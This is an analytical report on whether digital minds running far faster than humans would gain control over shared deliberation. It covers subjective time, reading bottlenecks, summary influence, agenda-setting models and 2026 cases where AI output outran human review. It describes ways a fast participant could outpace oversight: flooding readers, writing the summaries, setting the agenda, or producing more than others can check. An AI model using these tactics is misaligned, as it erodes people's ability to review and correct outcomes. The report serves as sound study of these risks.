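# Whether minds that run much faster would control shared deliberation

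## Subjective time, fast minds and what counts as control

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is software that copies the working of one particular human brain closely enough to think as that person would. Emulations of human brains do not exist yet, and people disagree about whether any present AI counts as a mind. Writers have long noticed that a digital mind's speed would depend on its hardware. The same software gets through more thought in an hour on a faster machine, and its speed need not match that of neurons.

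That difference would matter wherever digital minds and biological humans tried to decide something together, such as in a constitutional convention, a public consultation or a long collective inquiry into what humanity should value. Here, a fast participant is a member who runs many times faster than a human, and a slow participant is one who runs at human speed. The fast participant could write most of the drafts, approach every possible ally, have an answer ready for each objection and outlast opponents who need to sleep. These advantages might not be enough for it to get its way if it is no cleverer or richer than the others and has no more votes.

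### Subjective time

Wall-clock time is what an ordinary clock shows, and it is the same for everyone. Subjective time is the amount of thinking and experience a mind gets through. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, relate the two by a multiplication:

subjective time = wall-clock time × running speed

On their account, a computation that runs in half the time produces the same experience but ends sooner. The speed ratio, s, is the number of subjective hours a fast participant has for each hour of a slow one. The worked examples here all use s = 1,000, so a 30-day consultation gives a fast participant 30,000 subjective days, or about 82 years.

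| Wall-clock time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| A night's sleep (8 hours) | 11 months |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 30 days | 82 years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the standard picture of such a mind, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a thousand times, the thesis would take ten afternoons. To the emulation, other people seem to slow down by the same factor as falling teacups and the rest of the outside world. At a thousand times human speed, a participant who waits ten seconds for a slow one to answer a question experiences a wait of almost three hours.

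The part of the definition that mentions experience is contested because it assumes that digital minds have experiences. Influence over a group depends only on the other part, how much reasoning a mind can do in a given time. A system that felt nothing but could do 82 years of reasoning in a month would have the same advantage in an argument as an equally fast one that had experiences. Experience matters to the separate moral question of what a fast mind is owed.

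### How fast, and at what cost

The usual argument for thousandfold speeds starts by comparing computer hardware with neurons. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that electronic signals can also travel faster than nerve signals. They infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware.

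A computer's clock rate alone shows little about how fast an emulation would run, because the computer may need many cycles to do what one neuron does. In the chapter *Scales* of *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson compares the signal speeds and reaction times of neurons and circuits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. A neuron needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch some 10 billion times faster than that. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to work out whether one neuron fires, the emulation would still run about a million times faster than a brain. The 10,000 is an assumption, but even if the program needed a thousand times as many cycles, the emulation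 would reach s = 1,000.

Cost is the nearer limit on speed. A brain's neurons work in parallel, so a slow emulation can use one piece of hardware to simulate many neurons in turn. Doubling the hardware halves the number of neurons each piece has to simulate, so doubling the speed costs about twice as much. *The Age of Em* estimates that this holds up to at least a million times human speed, although expensive energy or cooling could lower the ceiling. Shulman and Bostrom also expect costs to rise roughly in line with speed at first and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Hanson guesses that a typical emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed, a figure he repeated in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy.

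Because cost rises in proportion to speed, the effects of speed are hard to study separately from those of wealth. A participant at s = 1,000 uses about a thousand times the hardware of the same mind at human speed. Holding wealth equal while speed differs requires assuming that hardware is very cheap or that someone else supplies it. In practice, fast participants will often be rich, and some of the influence that seems to come from their speed will come from their money.

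Distance also limits conversation between fast minds. Hanson estimates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed can meet naturally in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of one another. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which such a mind experiences as a tenth of a second, about the longest tolerable pause in conversation. Between London and Sydney, a signal through optical fibre takes around 170 milliseconds for the round trip, or nearly three subjective minutes. That delay would spoil a conversation but would hardly affect an exchange of written drafts, which is how most large deliberations run.

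Hanson also expects emulated brains to grow inflexible with experience, as human ones do, and in the interview he estimated their useful career at perhaps a subjective century. At s = 1,000, a century lasts 36 days. A fast emulation could spend most of its working life on a single 30-day consultation, and it would be past its best about a tenth of the way through a year-long inquiry. It could start again from a saved earlier copy of itself, but it would lose everything it had learned since. An AI of some other design might not grow inflexible in this way, so the limit applies most clearly to emulations.

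### Speed, intelligence and copies

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three ways the book says an intellect can exceed a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence does things that humans in practice cannot do. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. In this report, a fast participant has only the speed, so it is an ordinary person with far more time.

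Extra time does produce something like ability, though. A person who studies a question for 82 years will know far more about it than one who studies it for 30 days, even if they started out equal. That expertise counts as an effect of speed, because the slow participant would also have gained it with the same number of years. Insights that the slow participant would never have reached, even with unlimited time, count as effects of intelligence instead.

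Extra copies are easier to mistake for extra speed, since the same hardware can be used for either. For about the price of running one mind at s = 1,000, an owner could run a thousand copies of it at human speed, and either arrangement would produce 82 years of thought in 30 days. The fast mind would do this thinking in sequence, so each step could build on the last. Each copy would live through only a month, read only a month's worth of documents, and have to spend part of that month finding out what the other 999 had done. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact: a person at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one.

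Copying and speed differ more in their political effects. A thousand copies can claim a thousand votes and a thousand turns to speak. Bostrom and Shulman, who list the number of copies and the speed of computation as separate dimensions, warn that one person, one vote cannot remain unchanged once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause. A fast participant doesn't create this problem because it still has only one vote and one place on the list of speakers. Many fears about digital minds in politics are about copying, so they are not evidence about the effects of speed.

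### Present AI systems

Today's AI models write far faster than people, but they are not a clear case of fast minds. Developers measure output in tokens, fragments of text that are each about three-quarters of an English word. The newsletter item *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026) gives 78 tokens per second for a large Chinese model, about 23 times the pace of ordinary speech at 150 words a minute. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post from the chipmaker Cerebras, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 tokens per second on the company's special chips, about 225 times the pace of speech. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports up to 3,431 tokens per second for a small model, Gemma 4 31B, slightly more than a thousand times the pace of speech.

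So some machines can already produce text at s = 1,000, but the best ones finish work at a much lower ratio because they generate long stretches of reasoning first and often wait for other software. In November 2026 the top-scoring entry on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, a table kept by an independent testing company, took 198 seconds to produce the first word of an answer and 41.5 minutes per task. If such a task would take a professional eight hours, the speed ratio is about 12. Er's figures show a similar gap between writing speed and completion speed. GPT-5.6 Sol on the special chips wrote 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but got through the 2,500 questions of a hard academic test only seven times faster.

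Present AI systems also differ from people in ability and number, which makes the effect of speed hard to isolate. They surpass most people at some tasks and fall short at others, and their operators run many copies at once. When AI-written text overwhelms an institution, the number of copies may matter as much as their speed. Emulations are still the clearer case for reasoning about speed, even though they don't yet exist.

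### The long reflection

Philosophers most often encounter this question when discussing the long reflection. Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity, once safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, should take time to consider which future it wants before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. William MacAskill suggested perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years (quoted in MichaelA, *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). He now treats the long reflection as one of several candidates for a good intermediate state of society. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he calls for collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win out over time.

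*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that reflection need not take MacAskill's 10,000 years, because with AI assistance it might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. At s = 1,000, a fast participant could experience 10,000 years in ten years of wall-clock time, while a slow participant would experience only ten. A reflection that stopped when the fast participants had finished would give only them a long time to deliberate. Outside pressure could also cut the reflection short. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI-driven change will by default leave no time for extended deliberation.

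In one of the interviews, MacAskill proposed having AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while humans keep the judgement of what is right, or hand it over only gradually. This protects human control if control consists in making that judgement, but much less if whoever supplies the arguments can determine what the judges will conclude.

### What counts as control

Deliberation involves several tasks, and speed may help with each to a different degree. Members propose options in a form the group could adopt, inform one another about the facts, argue for and against the options, form coalitions by agreeing to act together, and decide by vote, by consensus or by letting a deadline pass. A fast participant can draft a proposal or an argument at its own speed, without waiting for anyone else. Gathering facts may depend on an experiment or a harvest, which faster thinking cannot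 speed up. Forming a coalition requires the other party's consent, which a slow ally gives at human speed. Casting a vote faster does not give it more weight.

A participant controls an outcome to the degree that their position moves the result toward their wishes, beyond what an equal share of influence would do. Being right and persuading others of it is not control in this sense. We can tell the two apart with the equal-time comparison, by asking whether the result would have been the same if the slow participants had as much subjective time as the fast ones.

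Suppose a group must choose what share of some resource to leave untouched, from 0 to 100 per cent. At the start it leans toward 40. A fast participant wants 80, and after a month of debate the group settles on 60. Now imagine that the slow participants too had 82 years to read, check and reply, and that with those years they would have settled on 45. Write b for the result the fast participant wants, x for the actual result and x* for the equal-time result. The control that speed gave is the distance by which the actual result lies closer to b:

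control through speed = |x* − b| − |x − b| = 35 − 20 = 15 points

The group moved by 20 points. It would still have moved by five if the others had had time to reply fully, so the fast participant's reasons account for those five. The other 15 came from nobody having time to answer. If the group had also ended at 60 with equal time, the fast participant would have had great influence but no control through speed.

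The comparison gives the slow participants as much subjective time as the fast one, instead of slowing the fast one down. Suppose a fast participant finds a fatal flaw in the favoured plan in its sixtieth subjective year of work and explains it on one page that everybody can follow, and the group drops the plan. At human speed, the participant would never have found the flaw and the plan would have passed, so slowing it down would make the discovery look like domination. If the comparison instead gives the slow participants more time, they read the page, search for a reply for as long as they like, find none and still drop the plan.

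No one can run the full test on biological humans, because they do not have 82 years to spare and their preferences would change in that time. An institution can approximate it by reopening a decision for another month and seeing whether the result changes. A closer approximation is possible if the slow participants are emulations, because Hanson's emulations can change speed by moving to other hardware. Even then, a single rerun would prove little. Chance affects how debates end, and the same people might settle on 45 one time and 52 the next, so x* is strictly an average over many runs.

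## Why slow participants' reading time is the scarce resource

A group can use one member's thinking only to the extent that the other members take it in. A fast participant may do 82 years' worth of thinking about a question during a 30-day consultation, but the slow participants still read or listen to its conclusions at human speed.

### Writing and reading at different speeds

Suppose a participant writes 1,000 words an hour and spends a third of all its hours writing. At human speed, it writes 8,000 words a day. At s = 1,000, a day contains 24,000 subjective hours, so the participant spends 8,000 of them writing and produces 8 million words. A slow participant who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, and would need 67 days to read what the fast participant writes in one day. Over a 30-day consultation, the fast participant would write 240 million words,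 and the slow one could read 1.5 per cent of them.

Slow participants start to fall behind on reading when the speed difference is well below a thousandfold. A person reads about 15 times as fast as a person writes, so one full-time reader can keep up with 15 writers at human speed. A single participant with a speed ratio above 15 writes more than that reader can read. Today's top-scoring AI system has a ratio of about 12, which is already close to that limit.

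Fast participants can easily keep up with what slow ones write. In two seconds of wall-clock time, a fast participant can read the 8,000 words that a slow one writes in a day, and it could read a day's writing by a thousand slow participants in about half an hour. It can therefore know everybody's position in detail, while they know only a small part of its own.

Slow participants could divide the reading among themselves. Sixty-seven of them, reading full-time, could keep up with one fast participant's output, but each would see only a small part of it and have no time left for any other author. These figures understate the work, because they count only reading time. Checking an argument takes longer than reading it, and a mathematician may spend days checking one page.

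But writing more does not by itself give a fast participant control. If the group ignores what it has no time to read, most of the 8 million words have no effect. The extra words matter where a rule requires someone to deal with them, as with large numbers of amendments or public comments, and where text can take effect without being read. Otherwise the fast participant has to compete for a share of the 120,000 words like everyone else.

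### Slow steps and the pressure to remove them

How much faster a whole process becomes depends on how much of it must still run at human speed. Suppose it takes one unit of time when everyone is slow, and a fraction f of that time goes on steps that fast participants cannot take over, such as the slow participants' reading. Those steps still take f. The remaining work shrinks from 1 − f to (1 − f)/s, so

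overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Fraction of the process at human speed (f) | Overall speed-up at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.001 | 500 |
| 0 | 1,000 |

If slow participants' work takes up a fraction f of the original time, faster minds can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/f. Suppose a charter needs 100 days at human speed, 90 for drafting and ten for the members to read it and vote. Drafters running a thousand times faster finish their part in a little over two hours, so the whole process takes just over ten days. The members' reading and voting now account for 99 per cent of that time.

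Faster drafters would barely speed up the charter, since making them another thousand times faster would save only those two hours. Halving the ten days would nearly double the overall speed, and eliminating them would multiply it a hundredfold. The fast drafters have the strongest motive to cut the ten days, which last 27 years for them, but slow participants who urgently need a decision have reason to cut them too. The time could therefore be cut without anyone intending to seize power.

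Slow participants use those ten days to find mistakes, object and refuse. Some slow steps, such as waiting for a committee's next meeting, are pure waste, and cutting them reduces nobody's influence. But cutting the reading makes the drafters' text less likely to be corrected, and the resulting difference would count as control under the equal-time comparison.

There is still a respectable case for hurrying. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) complain that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes rapidly. If a group responds too slowly, events or the people who acted first may settle the question before it does. That argument supports giving slow participants better tools for reading and replying, and supports removing them from the process only if no such tools would be enough.

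### What more thinking buys

A fast participant could submit a single page, without flooding anyone, and spend its 82 years making that page as good as possible. In a simple model, it writes N drafts and submits the best one. If the drafts are independent, their quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the writer can tell which is best, the expected quality of the best draft rises with N as follows.

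| Number of drafts (N) | Best draft, in standard deviations above the average draft |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Writing more drafts brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 takes a hundred times the work but improves the best draft by less than the first ten drafts did. If a slow participant can finish ten drafts in a month, a fast one at s = 1,000 can finish 10,000, but its best draft is only two and a half times as far above the average as the slow participant's best.

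The fast participant can nevertheless win nearly every time with only a modest lead in quality. If the participants are equally intelligent, all 10,010 drafts come from the same distribution, so the slow participant's ten include the best one only about once in a thousand consultations. A group that adopts the single best text will therefore almost always adopt the fast participant's. The lead matters much less if the group blends everyone's drafts or accepts any text that is good enough.

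The assumptions probably exaggerate the gain from extra drafts. One mind's drafts tend to resemble each other, and if any two have a correlation of 0.5 in quality, the best of 10,000 lies 2.7 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.9. The writer may also misjudge its own work. If its judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the draft it picks will on average be only 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Misjudgement is worst when quality depends on whether slow participants would accept the draft after thinking about it, because the writer can only guess at that until they read it, and they cannot read all 10,000.

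In other respects the model is too pessimistic about the value of extra time. A mind that works through its drafts in sequence learns from each one, so their average quality should improve. In some fields, quality also does not follow a bell curve, because rare successes far outweigh everything else. A successful proof is worth just as much after a thousand failed attempts. Extra time helps more in those fields than it does in polishing a compromise.

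In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, since a dog would never think of a theorem, however many thoughts it had. A fast participant of ordinary human intelligence likewise stays within the range of human thought, although it can search that range far more thoroughly. The slow participants could therefore in principle understand and check its best page, but they lack the time to do this for everything it writes.

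### Output that outran review in 2026

In 2026, AI systems in at least two fields, mathematics and software security, produced more work than the responsible people could check. The systems' ability and the number of copies contributed as well as their speed, but both cases show how unchecked work accumulates when checking remains at human speed.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all of them would take one person about 14 years. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*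 (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others depended on, so a reader of either dependent paper would have had to check the construction too.

Mathematicians can address this difficulty with Lean, a program that checks a proof once someone has rewritten it as code. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify every result. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. Lean determines whether the proof is correct, but a person still has to read the statement of the theorem to learn what the code proves.

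That reading can be substantial. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once. But a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. For another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

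The code may also prove less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper's title result was a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader in a hurry could easily have taken "comes with Lean code" to mean that a computer had checked the main theorem.

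In mathematics too, success at the fast part has led to calls to hurry the rest. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) sympathise with putting the whole subject into code that a computer can check, but they are deeply concerned by proposals to do it as quickly as possible. They think that doing it poorly would more likely than not cause lasting damage. Mathematics is the favourable case, because programs can check proofs. No program can check whether a proposal about what humanity should value says what the members meant, or whether they would accept it, so the members have to read it themselves.

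The backlog in software security is larger. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations the company's strongest models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws itself to maintainers, the programmers who keep open-source projects working, and keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that as of 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which 7,349 were in the public ledger. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report 193.

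Earlier counts show where the growth occurred. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May figure of 97 patched flaws. The other numbers come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Known to be fixed |
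|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between September and November, the models added 11,813 candidates and Anthropic recorded 15 more fixes. The count of fixes is surely too low. VulnCheck acknowledges that Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, since partners such as Microsoft may quietly patch their own software, and argues that VulnCheck, in some of its criticism, reads more into Anthropic's figures than they support.

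Anthropic's own account leaves little doubt that human review is delaying the work, though. Outside security firms reproduce each candidate flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". In May, it had said that it could not yet report many confirmed flaws "due to capacity limitations".

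In October the company began offering a service that sends the models' reports straight to maintainers who sign up, with no human review in between, because, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, manual review takes time. The maintainers now have to do the checking themselves. How much work that means depends on the quality of the reports, and the early evidence conflicts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings, of which Anthropic counted 85 as meeting its criteria, 11 as genuine but already known and one as invalid. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess.

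Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports. How easy a report is to check also matters. An engineer at OpenSSL, which maintains encryption software, told Pogorelec's publication that when a report includes a working attack, the recipient can verify it right away. Similarly, a fast participant in a deliberation can attach a short test to a long argument, such as the one page of a dataset on which the conclusion depends. It can use its speed to make its work easy to check, or to produce more than the others can read if it doesn't want them to check it.

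### Skipping and sampling

Readers who cannot read everything usually start by skipping texts that are too long, arrive too late or come from authors they don't know. A group can formalise this by limiting each member to a fixed number of pages. A fast participant then gains no advantage from volume, but it can still write 10,000 pages and submit the best. Informal skipping is less predictable, but it tends to favour early texts and familiar names, and a fast participant can easily be early.

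Sampling gives a fairer picture if the group samples by author rather than by passage. Suppose one fast participant writes 8 million words in a day and 99 slow ones write 8,000 each. A reader who picks passages at random from everything written will spend 91 per cent of the time on the fast participant's work, but only one per cent if they first pick an author at random and then a passage by that author.

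Samples reveal common faults much better than rare ones. A person who reads a random 1.5 per cent of the fast participant's daily output has a 1.5 per cent chance of finding a damaging clause that appears only once. If a hundred people each read their own random sample of that size, at least one of them will find it about 78 per cent of the time. They could cover the whole text by dividing it up, since together they can read 12 million words a day. But this would take most of their joint reading time for one member out of a hundred, and whoever found the clause would still have to recognise the danger without having read the rest.

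### The influence of whoever writes the summary

Most readers will want a summary. Reducing 8 million words to 2,000 means leaving out 3,999 of every 4,000, and the writer decides which points to keep, which to put first and how much space to give each side. Readers can follow a page reference to check that a statement in the summary matches its source, but to find out whether the summary omits something important, they would have to read the original 8 million words.

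*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 participants saw mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no summary, while others had an AI-written one that stressed either benefits or harms. Participants' attitudes moved toward the summary they saw by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If members' views on what share of a resource to leave untouched had a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of that size would move their average by five points. Summaries that stressed harms also changed how people said they would act and which policies they supported, but the effect of benefit summaries on those two measures was too small to distinguish from chance. Benefit summaries moved attitudes more among participants who knew less about the topic. Slow participants who have read 1.5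 per cent of the material would similarly know little about it.

A summary has more influence when people see it before the material it summarises. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products in stages, seeing either an AI summary or customers' own reviews first. The researchers had reversed the meaning of some summaries to make them conflict with the reviews. Whichever source came first anchored people's judgement. Reviews could change an impression left by the summary, but not the reverse. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them. Judging products is very different from moral deliberation, but the result suggests that having members read some original contributions before any summary would be a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues also cite work by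 Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised social media discussions look balanced. A group that relied on such summaries might wrongly think it was close to agreement.

The writer has even more influence if the group adopts the summary as its own text. Interest in using AI to write such texts largely began with the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public deliberation. The system writes candidate group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms. Participants often preferred these to statements by human mediators, as Anthis, Burke and colleagues note in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). Inviting criticism gives participants a chance to correct the writer. The fact that they like the result is weaker evidence that it represents them,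 because people can be content with a smoothly worded statement that decides a disputed point against them without saying so.

Anthis and colleagues ran into this when they simulated people with AI, gave each an AI agent to represent them, and had another AI write the group's policy. In all 1,000 deliberations, the agents agreed on a written statement at the first opportunity, and the simulated people were readily satisfied. The researchers then ran 5,947 deliberations in which groups divided a budget among four priorities, so more for one meant less for another. They measured how close the final division came to what each simulated person had wanted at the start.

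Each agent sent one message per round, but those instructed to write longer messages, within a range of about 5 to 100 words, got results closer to their person's wishes. So did those who spoke later, cooperated less or asked for specific numbers. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. The policy writer, an AI with no stake in the outcome, gave more weight to those who wrote more, which shows that a neutral summariser can favour longer contributions. It read only a few short messages, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a human reading millions of words. A fast participant can always write longer messages unless a rule stops it.

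Speed also affects who can do the summarising. A fast participant can write the 2,000 words in two subjective hours, or about seven seconds of real time. A slow participant would first have to read the material for 67 days, by which time there would be another 536 million words. Any complete summary by a single author will therefore come from a fast participant or from an AI system working for one side or for the group. Speed does not determine which of them the slow participants will trust. If slow participants can appoint the summariser themselves, or compare several from opposing sides and read the original wherever the summaries disagree, they keep much of the influence that a single summariser chosen by the fast participants would otherwise have.

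## Drafting most of the proposals

At s = 1,000, a fast participant could write nearly all the texts that a group votes on. How much that matters depends on who else may submit or change texts, the order of the votes, and how the group counts them.

### One proposal, take it or leave it

The simplest case has one proposal and one vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts a budget to local voters. The voters can accept or reject it, but nobody can amend it or offer another, so the official is the agenda-setter under a closed rule. If they reject it, the status quo applies, which might be last year's spending or no spending at all.

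Suppose again that a group must choose what share of a resource to leave untouched, from 0 to 100 per cent, and that each member prefers results closer to their favourite. The median voter wants 50, with as many members wanting more as wanting less. The status quo is 20 and the agenda-setter wants 90. A proposal of 90 would fail, because it is 40 points from the median voter's favourite and the status quo is only 30 points away. A proposal of 80 is also 30 points away. In the model, a voter who finds the proposal and the status quo equally good votes yes, so the median voter and everyone who wants more than 50 accept, and the setter gets 80.

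The worse the status quo is for the voters, the more they will accept to escape it.

| Status quo | What the median voter would accept | Result if the setter wants 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 |

In the last row no majority would go above 70, so the setter leaves things as they are. Usually the law fixes the status quo and the setter cannot change it. In Oregon, for example, school boards could levy a certain amount without a vote, under a formula that started from the district's spending in 1916. Other things equal, the model predicts that districts with low spending in 1916 would approve larger school budgets decades later, because rejecting a budget would leave their schools with less money. Romer and Rosenthal also reach the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the setter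 can raise some tax without a vote, since the setter can then no longer threaten them with no service at all.

The setter's power comes from what Romer and Rosenthal call "barriers to entry", not from writing speed. The median voter cannot hold out for 50 because nobody else can offer an alternative. A fast participant gains that power through speed only if the rules give the single proposal to whoever is quickest, for example by putting the first complete draft to a vote. It would then always be the setter and get 80. If all members had equal subjective time, each would be equally likely to finish first, and with their wishes spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average result would be 50. By the measure introduced earlier, control through speed is |50 − 90| − |80 − 90| = 30 points, and choosing the proposer by lot would remove it.

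Even a setter chosen by lot can gain from speed, because speed can help it predict what the median voter will accept. Suppose the setter knows only that the median lies somewhere between 40 and 60, with every value equally likely. Its best proposal is then 60, which is certain to pass, because the risk of falling back to 20 outweighs the gain from proposing anything higher. A fast participant that has read everything the members ever wrote on the subject may know that the median is 50, and can then safely propose 80, gaining 20 points.

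An open rule removes most of the setter's power. If any member may move to replace 80 with another number, somebody can propose 50, and no other number can beat 50 in a head-to-head vote. The result is then 50 no matter who wrote the first draft or how many drafts they wrote.

A slow participant can write that amendment in less than a minute, because the whole proposal is a single number. If the proposal is a 400-page charter, finding the clauses that move the result away from the middle could take months, and an open rule protects slow participants only from the clauses they find. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the original model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The model has one issue and one vote, and its voters know exactly what they would be getting.

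### Several issues and a sequence of votes

The median position beats all others because the members differ along a single line. When a decision has several parts, such as how much of a resource to save, who manages it and who pays, there is usually no proposal that beats every other. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that a setter who controls the order of votes can then lead members to almost any result if they vote sincerely, each time choosing whichever of two options they like better. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved more generally that a chain of options connects almost any two, with a majority preferring each option in the chain to the one before it.

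Dividing money shows how such a chain works. Three voters have 100 coins between them. A setter, who starts with no coins and has no vote, proposes new ways to divide the coins, and a proposal passes if two of the three voters would gain from it.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First | 0 | 34 | 34 | 32 | Voters 2 and 3 |
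| Second | 1 | 35 | 0 | 64 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 1 | 97 | Voters 1 and 3 |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and at the end the voters have three coins left.

Voters who look ahead should be harder to lead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) reviews what theorists found when they dropped the assumption of sincere voting. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast considered a setter who must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance to voters who foresee where it leads. Such a setter can obtain only results that the status quo does not cover. One option covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every option that beats it also beats the other. The options that nothing covers form the uncovered set, which usually lies near the middle of what members want.

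Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four plans and three voters. The first voter ranks the plans Z, W, X, Y; the second ranks them X, Y, Z, W; and the third ranks them Y, Z, W, X. The setter likes W best and Z, the status quo, least. A majority of sincere voters would approve each move from Z to Y, Y to X, and X to W. But Z covers W, because all three voters prefer Z to W and Y, the only plan that beats Z, also beats W. A setter with a fixed sequence can get no better than X against voters who look ahead.

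This limit disappears if the setter can write each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote, as chairs and party leaders often can. Ali and colleagues prove that such a setter gets its favourite result, however far ahead the voters look, if there are enough rounds and if, for every other result, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The second condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, and also when proposals can include payments. A setter whose issue has only one or two dimensions can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues, even settled ones.

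Three rounds are enough for a division of money. In the example, voter 1 looks ahead and votes for the first proposal even though it takes away all 34 of voter 1's coins. If it failed, the remaining two rounds would end at the division in the second row of proposals, where voter 1 has one coin. If it passes, voter 1 ends with two. Voter 3 reasons the same way, so the proposal gets a majority.

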